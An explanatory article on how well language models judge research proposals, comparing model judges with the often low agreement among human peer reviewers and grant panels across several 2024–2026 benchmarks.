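# How Well AI Models Judge the Quality and Promise of Research Ideas

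## What does it mean to judge a research idea well?

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. Scientists use it when they pick a thesis topic or drop a line of work that still seems sound. Researchers now ask language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make some of these judgments too, by ranking proposals, reviewing papers and suggesting the next experiment. How well the models do depends a lot on which kind of judgment is tested and what counts as a right answer.

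The idea of research taste is much older than AI models. The scientist W. I. B. Beveridge, in a mid-century book quoted by The Marginalian (2012), wrote that taste matters in choosing subjects and recognising promising clues. He compared it to the way a practised writer feels that a sentence is correct without parsing it. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, a test of AI research agents, cites a later talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming, *You and Your Research*. Hamming (1986) asked why so few scientists make significant contributions, and part of his answer was that most of them work on problems they believe are unimportant. He spoke of "important problems" rather than taste. He did not count time travel, teleportation or antigravity as important, even though solving them would bring a Nobel Prize and any amount of money, because nobody had "a reasonable attack" on them. On this view, a good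 judge of problems has to weigh both what an answer would be worth and whether there is a reasonable way to pursue it.

### Why the question is pressing

Running an experiment used to take up most of a researcher's time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, though the computing still costs money. That leaves the question of which experiments are worth running. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 did 800 hours of research over five days, at about $22 an hour. Few research groups could carefully check work produced at that rate. Peer review is also under strain. *Skills, Benchmarks, and Verification Are What AI-Assisted Research Needs* describes a growing number of low-quality machine-written submissions, and papers with fabricated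 citations that passed review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

Judging ideas well probably matters most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes handing more and more of this research to AI agents as a leading proposal for aligning systems far smarter than people. People or agents must then pick the right research directions. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck is already making this choice and turning vague worries into precise questions. AI companies do not seem to have handed the choice to agents yet. Kanke reports that the evaluation group METR looked at agents inside four leading labs and found no evidence that any lab relied on them to set its research agenda.

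In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the nine-agent project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call it debatable whether automated research needs taste or just enough variety in what the agents try. If attempts take few resources and a score shows which ones worked, an agent can try many ideas instead of choosing among them first. That seems right for problems with a score, like theirs. But Anthropic concedes that most alignment problems are much less neat. Without a score, somebody has to judge each additional attempt.

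### The separate skills

"Taste" covers several jobs that people tend to run together:

- choosing a problem, meaning deciding which question deserves months of work at all
- comparing proposals, where a research proposal is a written plan for a study that nobody has yet carried out
- predicting a result
- designing the next experiment
- reading the evidence once it comes in
- reviewing finished work

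A person can be good at judging whether a study is worth doing but bad at predicting its result, or the reverse. Suppose 12% of a hospital's patients miss their appointments even though the hospital texts them a reminder the night before. A researcher proposes adding the doctor's name to the text. A clinic manager, who knows how much of the doctors' time missed appointments waste, ranks this study well above one on repainting the waiting rooms. She guesses that the new text will halve the missed appointments. A statistician who has read dozens of reminder trials forecasts a drop of one percentage point, and a large trial finds exactly that. The manager picked a worthwhile problem but overestimated the effect sixfold. The statistician forecast the effect correctly, but he would have been just as willing to forecast the effect of repainting, and he has no view on whether either study is worth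 a year of work.

Nothing so far shows that either of them can design a trial. The designer has to realize that half the patients must keep getting the old text during the same weeks, since attendance also varies with the weather and school holidays. Someone also has to interpret the result correctly. Patients who would have missed their appointments might now cancel late the night before, which would look like progress in the data but leave the doctor's slot just as empty. A journal reviewer has a different task, which is to check whether the finished paper's claims follow from its data, and this doesn't require the manager's foresight.

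Readers should be suspicious of a single number for a model's "taste", because judging research ideas takes several skills. These skills also differ in how quickly judgments can be checked. Flaws in an experiment's design often become clear within days, while it can take years to learn that a problem was badly chosen, so judgments about design are much easier to test.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses it to include picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the ability to judge and propose ideas that will have long-term impact. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) uses it to mean the range of ideas that a person or a model tends to produce. In this last sense, a model that keeps proposing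 to join two existing bodies of work has narrow taste, even if each proposal is reasonable on its own.

### Four yardsticks

To tell whether a judgment is good, we need a reference for which choices are worth making. *IdeaTaste* (2026) identifies this need as the difficulty in testing taste. Researchers mostly use one of four standards, which can give different verdicts on the same study. For example, hospital managers might be delighted with the reminder trial and a good journal might publish it, but other researchers might never cite it.

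Expert preference means showing proposals to experienced researchers and asking which they think are better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses it for AI safety research, where much of the work concerns risks from systems that nobody has built yet, and experiments can't settle questions about those risks today. Experts can judge how much a question matters as well as whether the plan will work, and they can do so before anyone spends money on the project. But experts disagree with one another, and a whole field can overlook the same things, so a model that does well on this measure has learned to agree with the experts even where they are wrong.

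Acceptance decisions by conferences and journals exist in large numbers, and several people have usually read the full paper before each one. But the decisions reflect the execution and writing as well as the idea, so a good idea with a sloppy experiment can be rejected. For a borderline paper, the decision can depend heavily on who reviewed it.

Citations show whether other scientists found a use for a paper, although papers are also cited for being wrong. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect over all future years, and they score a judge on how often it picks the paper with more citations. Raw counts would mostly reward old papers in crowded fields, so they compare only papers from the same field and about the same date. Fashionable topics within a field can still have an advantage. In one of their worked examples, the model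 correctly picks a paper on an optimization algorithm over one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms of that sort stay useful for longer. That reason is sensible, but it concerns the topic and would apply even if the paper were mediocre.

*IdeaTaste* uses a related measure, scoring a model by how closely a large set of its proposals matches what a research community goes on to publish. When experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who wrote them, they gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. This suggests that, at least for current models, the test does not penalize originality.

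Measured outcomes are the results of running the study. They are the only measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the idea, and they are clearly the right one for judging forecasts. They are also expensive to obtain and depend on how well somebody carried out the study. They can miss a study's value entirely, since an experiment with a foregone conclusion will come out as predicted and teach nobody anything.

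Whether an idea counts as having worked can depend on the threshold chosen for success. Kanke had agents state in advance what result would count as a success. Four of them proposed similar experiments on whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and three AI reviewers read all four results as supporting the idea. Three of the agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. Across the study, the reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their stated target.

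### Before and after the result

Someone judging a research proposal has only the plan, while someone judging a finished paper also knows or can guess how things turned out, because the abstract usually gives the result. Success at judging finished papers is therefore weak evidence of the ability to judge proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn call judging proposals prospective and judging finished papers retrospective. They count most existing tests of research judgment as retrospective, including those that ask a model to rank completed papers.

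The difference matters because judgments of ideas often change once somebody tries them, as *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes in its study of the choices agents make partway through long tasks. Wen and colleagues saw this when they had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Many sounded principled but did not work, and agents that committed to them early wasted computing time that they could have redirected after the first bad results.

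### The basic measures

Pairwise accuracy is how often a judge picks the better of two items. If the manager sees ten pairs of proposals and picks the better one in seven, her pairwise accuracy is 70%. Guessing gives 50%, the chance level, so a score of 60% is only ten points better than guessing. Luck also affects scores more on small tests. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs in the test that Baig and colleagues built would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts.

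Chance accuracy can be lower than 50%. Tong and colleagues show each pair twice, with the order reversed, and give credit only if the model is right both times. Random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and a model that always picks the first option scores zero. The smallest model in their main test scored 5.3% before training, probably because its answers changed with the order rather than because its judgment was extremely poor.

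Correlation measures how closely predictions follow outcomes, on a scale from -1 to 1. Suppose the statistician forecasts that five different reminder texts will cut missed visits by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and the true figures are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every forecast is ten times too large. His forecasts would correctly identify the best text to send, but they are far too inflated to show whether sending it is worthwhile. Many papers report the square of the correlation, R squared, which is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common. A correlation of 0.7 gives an R squared of 0.49.

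Calibration is the match between how sure a judge is and how often it is right. If a forecaster says "80% likely" about ten experiments, eight of them should succeed. But if three in ten reminder trials succeed, a forecaster who says "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing between them. Kanke therefore checks whether the agents' forecasts beat the base rate, the overall frequency of success.

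All of these numbers mean little if the model already had the answers. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain nothing. If a journal published the reminder trial in March 2025 and the model's cutoff is January 2026, the model may be recalling the one-point drop rather than forecasting it. Leakage occurs when a test answer reaches the model through its training data or a search. A model with a cutoff before March 2025 could still find the trial online, or its training data could include an early draft. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) lists telling reasoning from retrieval among the central problems in testing scientific AI.

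Testers have a few defences. Tong and colleagues trained their judge on papers from 2024 and earlier, and also tested it on papers from 2025. Kanke started from papers that first appeared in August and September 2026 and tested the agents in early October, when there was little follow-up work for them to find. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and keep them private, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from inspecting it.

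## How far do human experts agree about research quality?

We need to know how much experts agree with one another before we can interpret a model's score. If a model and an expert picked the same proposal in 60% of pairs, that would be a poor result if a second expert matched the first in 90% of pairs, but a good one if the second expert matched the first in only 56%.

### Two committees for the same paper

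*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits an experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

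The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it was more than five times as large. It again sent 10% of the papers to two committees, this time without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) were rejected by the other.

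Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35% of them. The real committees disagreed on 23%, which is closer to chance than to perfect agreement. The 23% slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts 118 papers that were withdrawn after the first reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

One committee accepted only 15% of the papers that the other rejected. Conferences reject most papers, so committees choosing at random would also agree more often about rejections than acceptances. The real committees reversed each other's decisions about a third less often than random ones would have, for accepted and rejected papers alike, so these figures don't show that reviewers recognize bad papers more reliably than good ones.

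The committees agreed much less about which papers were the best. One chose 29 papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance. This suggests that expert judgment is an unreliable way to find the few outstanding ideas among many decent ones.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the other committee's reviews to the senior reviewers responsible for the split papers. These reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked the papers they had written together.

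### Grant reviewers

Reviewing grant applications is closer to judging research ideas, since reviewers see a plan and no results. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found no agreement about the applications' quality. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes Pier's explanation that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

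Studies of grant review usually report reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. It is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores. The reliability estimate for the study by Pier and colleagues is zero, and the data are compatible with values up to 0.14.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that the NIH had funded all 25 applications. If every proposal is good, there is little real difference for reviewers to agree about. In a sample of 2,076 applications across the full range of quality, they put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.34. Averaging several reviewers helps, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n reviewers, each with reliability r, is

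nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With three reviewers this gives 1.02/1.68, or 0.61, which is respectable. When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the best-scoring two thirds of the applications, their estimate fell to zero. Some of that fall occurred because they selected the applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. But the basic objection, that any test will show less agreement when the range of proposals is narrower, seems right.

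A narrow range of quality doesn't fully explain the low agreement, though. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, half of them early versions that the NIH had turned down. They estimated that the average of three reviews has a reliability of only 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviews.

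In the largest and newest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. A funder would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Agreement is much higher in some schemes. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, report very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union research program, even before they discussed the proposals.

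### Do good scores predict impact?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers based on their number of references. To see whether reviewers had picked the right papers, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years after the conference. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two accepted papers.

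This is better evidence that reviewers can spot weak papers but not rank strong ones. However, the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores lowers correlations just as it lowers reliability. Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence predicted citations best (0.25), perhaps because clear papers are easier both to review and to use.

Grant review scores predict citations across the full range of funded grants, but only weakly among the best-scoring ones. Li and Agha (2015; annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*) studied 137,215 funded NIH grants. Grants scored one standard deviation worse received about 15% fewer citations, even when applicants had similar track records and institutions. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed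 the same data but kept only grants with scores in the top 20%, where most funding decisions now fall. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant with above-median citations was compared with one below the median, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time.

Both results can be true, because scores carry some information across a wide range of proposals but very little about which of two good proposals will turn out better. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that funders negotiate changes with applicants after the review, so a score may reflect flaws that the researchers fixed before they started.

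### Experts disagree with themselves

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, every researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent human-written paper in their field. The human idea was the same in both rounds, though the researchers didn't know it would be repeated. They scored each idea on overall quality and eight narrower criteria, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

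The test-retest reliability for overall quality was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76), where 1 would mean that the second ratings matched the first perfectly. Ratings of originality were about as stable (0.60), but ratings of clarity were much less stable (0.28). On the scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed.

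These figures come from 63 repeated ideas, one per person, rather than from all 7,938 ratings. They may also be too high, because a harsh rater will tend to be harsh both times, which raises the measured reliability even if the rater can't tell good ideas from bad ones.

The evidence that standards moved in a particular direction, as "drift" suggests, is weak. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, and the researchers gave the criteria about the same weight in both rounds. But even noise can mislead people who build AI systems. Zhang and colleagues used the first-round ratings to tune a system that selected ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the rating of the unchanged idea rose by more than that, so the gain isn't clear evidence of progress.

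### The arithmetic of a noisy standard

Under some assumptions, we can work out how accurate raters are from how often they agree. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that two raters each spot it with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree on 56% of pairs, q is about 67%, because 0.67² + 0.33² is about 0.56. If they agree on 72%, q is about 83%.

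Rater error limits how high a model can score. If a rater picks the better of two proposals 67% of the time, a perfect model would agree with that rater only 67% of the time. A model that agreed with the same rater 60% of the time would be picking the better proposal about 79% of the time, even though its score would look weak. Using more raters raises the limit, because the majority verdict of three such raters is right about 75% of the time.

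The assumptions can fail in several ways:

- **Unequal raters.** One rater who is right 90% of the time and another who is right 57.5% of the time also agree on 56% of pairs.
- **Shared mistakes.** If both raters favor the same fashionable topics, they agree more often without being more accurate, so the formula overestimates q.
- **Mixed difficulty.** If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are pure guesswork, raters are right 75% of the time, but they agree on 75% of pairs and the formula gives 85%.
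- **Lopsided choices.** At NeurIPS, committees drawing lots would have agreed on 65% of papers simply because they rejected most of them. The formula would put their accuracy at 77%.

The equation has a second solution, in which raters are right only 33% of the time, so agreement on 56% of pairs can't by itself show that experts do better than guessing.

### Hard to see, or different things wanted?

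The most important assumption is that one proposal really is better than another. Low agreement among experts might mean that quality is real but hard to judge, or that experts value different things.

Suppose two thirds of a field care most about whether a study will change practice, and the rest care most about whether it explains why something happens. In every pair on a test, one proposal is more likely to change practice and the other explains more. Even if everyone applies their own standard perfectly, two researchers picked at random agree only 56% of the time. A model that always picks the majority's choice matches a randomly picked researcher 67% of the time. The raters who were trying to judge a common truth, and were right two thirds of the time, produced the same numbers, so we can't tell from agreement rates which situation we are in.

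If experts disagreed only because they value different things, each should still give consistent ratings when asked twice. The researchers at Duke matched their own earlier ratings better (0.59) than single grant reviewers usually match each other (roughly 0.2 to 0.35), but far from perfectly. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different material, but it suggests that experts disagree partly because they value different things and partly because they misjudge the work. The NeurIPS cases also suggest both explanations. A reviewer who misses an error in a proof has misjudged the paper, while many of the senior reviewers who stood by their decisions may have valued different things. Raters also disagreed in two tests of research ideas that matter for models, one by Si, Yang and Hashimoto and the other the *TASTE* test of AI safety proposals.

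If experts disagree because quality is real but hard to judge, a model that matches a typical expert is about as fallible as that expert, and a model could do better by learning from many experts whose mistakes cancel out. If they disagree because they value different things, a model that predicts their colleagues' choices better than they do may only have learned which preferences are common. Such a model would be useful for predicting how a panel will vote, but if it were used to decide what to fund, it would always favor the kind of project the majority prefers.

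Cortes and Lawrence raise a similar worry about human committees. They argue that since reviewers will make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same type of paper doesn't lose out every time. An unconventional proposal that fails with one panel can still succeed with another, but it would lose that second chance if every panel relied on the same model.

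## Can models rank research proposals as experts do?

When all the proposals are AI-written, the best models of 2026 agree with experts about which are better roughly as closely as experts agree with one another. They do much worse at deciding whether a single proposal is good enough to pursue. Most models approve too many weak plans, and telling them to be stricter mostly makes them reject good plans too.

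### The first large blind test

In 2024, model judges did no better than guessing. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. All the ideas were about better ways to prompt language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, discarded near-duplicates, and ranked the roughly 200 left per topic. A model then rewrote every idea in the same style so that reviewers couldn't tell from the prose whether it came from a person or the agent.

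Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The human ideas probably weren't the writers' best, since most writers thought of theirs on the spot and, on average, placed them in the top 43% of their past ideas.

Si and colleagues then tested whether model judges could tell the quarter of ideas with the highest average scores from the quarter with the lowest. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, was right 53.3% of the time. The other four scored between 43% and 52%. When the researchers split the human reviewers in half and ran a similar test, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time.

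The gap between 53.3% and 56.1% means very little, because the published percentages fit a test of about 60 ideas, which would put the best judge only about two ideas behind. All five judges scored close to chance, which is more informative than the gap.

The same Claude judge had done much better on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Given an accepted and a rejected paper, both rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. But human reviewers also agreed with each other much more about ICLR papers (71.9%) than about the new ideas. This suggests that untested ideas are harder for both humans and models to judge, although the model may also have seen some of the ICLR papers in training.

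### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

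After the experiments, the AI ideas' average score for effectiveness fell by 1.88 points and their average overall score by 1.98, while the human ideas' scores fell by only 0.05 and 0.63. The human ideas ended up scoring higher on every measure, but there were so few projects that this final difference could be due to chance.

Luck may explain part of the drop. The 24 AI ideas started with an expected effectiveness of 6.0, about half a point above the average for all the AI ideas in the first study. Ideas that score unusually well once tend to score lower the next time, but this can't explain a drop of nearly two points.

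The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict," but thought the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. Afterwards, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. They also noticed missing comparisons, though the proposals had lacked them too. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others called for human evaluators. The researchers used automatic scoring instead to save money, but excluding those six ideas didn't change the results.

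For overall quality, the correlation between a proposal's score and the finished paper's score was 0.16 for human ideas and -0.09 for AI ideas. The samples are so small that the data are compatible with correlations up to about 0.57 and 0.32. But for these 43 projects, a model that perfectly reproduced the proposal reviewers' scores would have predicted the finished papers' scores poorly.

### Ranking in 2026

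Newer models match experts' first impressions much more closely. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several model judges scored 72 AI-generated ideas across 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Agreement was lowest on soundness for both experts and models.

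*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports similar figures for 50 AI-generated proposals. Two experts correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the three best models at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. That looks like a tie, but an average of two people is easier to match than one person. If any two experts correlate at r, a third expert should correlate with the average of two at

r / √((1 + r)/2)

With r at 0.56, this gives 0.63. The best models were therefore slightly worse than another expert would have been.

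The largest comparison, *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), had less favorable results. It had 105 computer scientists make over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-generated ideas. Most of the 14 models tested as judges matched the experts less than 70% of the time, and the best reached 72.56% on overall quality. The models did worst on feasibility, which requires spotting a plan that sounds plausible but won't work. Experts who saw the same pair agreed with each other only 56.8% of the time, but the two figures are based on different measures, so they don't show that the best model outperformed the experts.

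These three studies used only AI-generated ideas. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,267 real British grant applications. Confidentiality rules limited the study to fairly small models that could run offline. Scores from the best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. The gap was much larger for the panel members who assessed the shortlisted applications, with a correlation of 0.14 between the model and members, compared with 0.38 between members. However, the panel members had first read the reviewers' scores and comments, while the model had only two sections of each application.

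Current models seem to rank proposals nearly as well as an additional reviewer would. The remaining failures occur when a model has to give a verdict or a score, or when the proposals come from both people and models.

### Approving too much

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell if a planned experiment would properly test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026 and kept those whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 from papers that reviewers had rated sound and 458 from papers rated unsound.

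With a standard prompt, twelve models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved 20% of the unsound proposals but rejected nearly two thirds of the sound ones. The average of the share of unsound proposals rejected and the share of sound ones approved measures how well a model tells the two apart, and guessing would score 50%.

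| Model and prompt | Unsound rejected | Sound approved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve, standard | 26% | 92% | 59% |
| All twelve, strict | 80% | 36% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 65% | 75% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28% | 97% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72% | 66% | 69% |

Across the twelve models, the strict prompt changed which mistakes they made but did not make them better judges. Their tendency to approve is partly a fault of prompting, since a different instruction can remove it, but they remain weak at telling sound plans from unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and improved with the strict prompt, which suggests that its standard for approval had simply been too low.

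The conference reviewers saw the full papers, so they might have marked some down for flaws that only the results revealed. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound.

According to the published percentages, the researchers agreed with the conference reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals. They rejected 92% of the plans that the reviewers had found unsound, while the models rejected 35%. The researchers also rejected 42% of the plans that the reviewers had found sound, but their average on the measure in the table was still 75%, compared with 59% for the models with the standard prompt. The flaws were mostly visible in the plans, and the researchers were better than the models at using them to reach a verdict.

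The models' explanations suggest why they approve flawed plans. One proposal was to train a speech system on audio and video but run it on audio alone. It claimed this would save computing, but the plan did not include measuring how much computing the system used. GPT-5.4 pointed this out and still rated the plan sound because the plan had familiar datasets, sensible comparisons and standard accuracy measures. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover the missing measurement implicitly. Ho and colleagues think that models may give too little weight to problems they have already identified, especially if they take "sound" to mean "not fundamentally flawed". This explanation rests on a few examples, but it fits another of their experiments, in which GPT-5.4 recognized fatal flaws even though it is too forgiving of ordinary ones. When they replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound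 proposals with ones from an unrelated field, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

Several obvious remedies did little:

- **Searching the literature.** A system that looked up earlier work before scoring each plan still approved 66% of the unsound proposals, even with a demanding cutoff of 8 out of 10.
- **Using a larger model.** In one family of models, the version with 35 billion parameters rejected fewer unsound plans (19%) than the version with 2 billion (31%).
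- **Removing the training that makes models agreeable.** Many people suspect that assistants approve too much because developers train them to please users. But a model without that training rejected 19% of the unsound plans, the same as the assistant built from it.

### Bunched scores

Models also tend to give nearly everything a similar score. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that 26 models had proposed from the puzzles in their own recent papers. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The scientists used the whole scale from 1 to 9 and were often harsh. Three model judges rated almost everything slightly above the middle, and the correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. Encouraging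 the judges to use extreme scores barely widened the range.

Scores bunch together when a model sees one idea at a time, because it has nothing to compare the idea with and gives a safe score. Many ideas then receive the same score, and the differences between the rest are small enough for random variation to change their order. Bao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that a scientist had rated differently. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each hypothesis separately for novelty, it picked the one the scientist had rated higher 30% of the time, probably because equal scores counted as misses. When it compared the two hypotheses directly, it reached 53%. With the same change, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web improved from 43% to 61%.

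So bunching comes largely from how people ask for the judgment, and asking for a direct comparison avoids much of it. Averaging several scores can also help. Gemma's scores for the British grant applications had less than half the spread of the reviewers' scores, but Thelwall and colleagues averaged ten scores for each application and used only the order. Using only the order avoided doubts about the scale, though it couldn't give the model knowledge it lacked.

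Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found the same bunching even when models gave good reasons. They built RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from ICLR submissions whose reviewers had largely agreed about novelty. Each model received an idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then scored the idea from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative") and explained why.

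The models' explanations were good. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what earlier work had already done and 86% of their points about what was new, and they almost never included anything invented. These figures are somewhat inflated because the models gave many more arguments than the reviewers did, and another model decided which arguments matched.

Schopf and Färber found that the models scored poorly on F1, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of the ideas in a category and rarely puts other ideas there. GPT-5, the best of the seven models, averaged 17.2 out of 100 across the five categories. No model identified any of the 15 test ideas that the reviewers had found not novel. GPT-5's scores differed from the reviewers' scores by 0.93 points on average, whereas giving every idea a 3 would have produced an average difference of 0.86.

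Uncertainty could explain why the models' scores stayed near the middle, since a middling guess is rarely very wrong, but it doesn't explain why they were also too high. The gap more likely arises because listing what is old and new about an idea is a different task from deciding how much each point matters. A reviewer may reject an idea because of one earlier paper, while a model may mention the same paper, list four points in the idea's favor and give it a 4. Some of the errors may come from the test itself, since Schopf and Färber converted the reviewers' ratings to a scale the reviewers had never used. Anyone using a model to check novelty should probably read its comparison with earlier work and ignore its score.

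### Changing the question

The strict prompt in the soundness test asked for a higher standard, so a good judge should approve fewer proposals. But the drop was extreme for GPT-5.4, which went from approving 75% of the sound proposals to approving none, not even those from papers that ICLR had selected for talks or other special recognition.

A model that picks one of two hypotheses as more novel should pick the other when asked which is less novel. But Bao and colleagues found that rewording a comparison in logically equivalent ways shifted model judges' preferences. Although direct comparison reduces bunching, its results can depend on the phrasing.

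If a model rates two ideas almost equally, a small change in the prompt's wording can reverse their order. Averaging the answers to several differently worded prompts should cancel some of this noise. Thelwall and colleagues did this with ten prompts, and the combined score usually matched the reviewers best. Averaging can't correct a bias that appears with every wording, such as a general tendency to approve.

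### Favoring ideas from models

Model judges may also favor ideas that models wrote. Bao and colleagues had two models rate the novelty of the scientists' hypotheses and of AI-generated ones for the same puzzles. On average, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36.

The AI hypotheses might really have been more novel, so Gemini's gap doesn't prove bias. The scientists in the study rated only AI hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether the difference was real. In the 2024 experiment, human reviewers who didn't know the source of the ideas also rated the AI ones more novel, by 0.8 points on a similar scale. Gemini's gap was nearly three times as large, which makes some bias likely, but the studies covered different fields and models.

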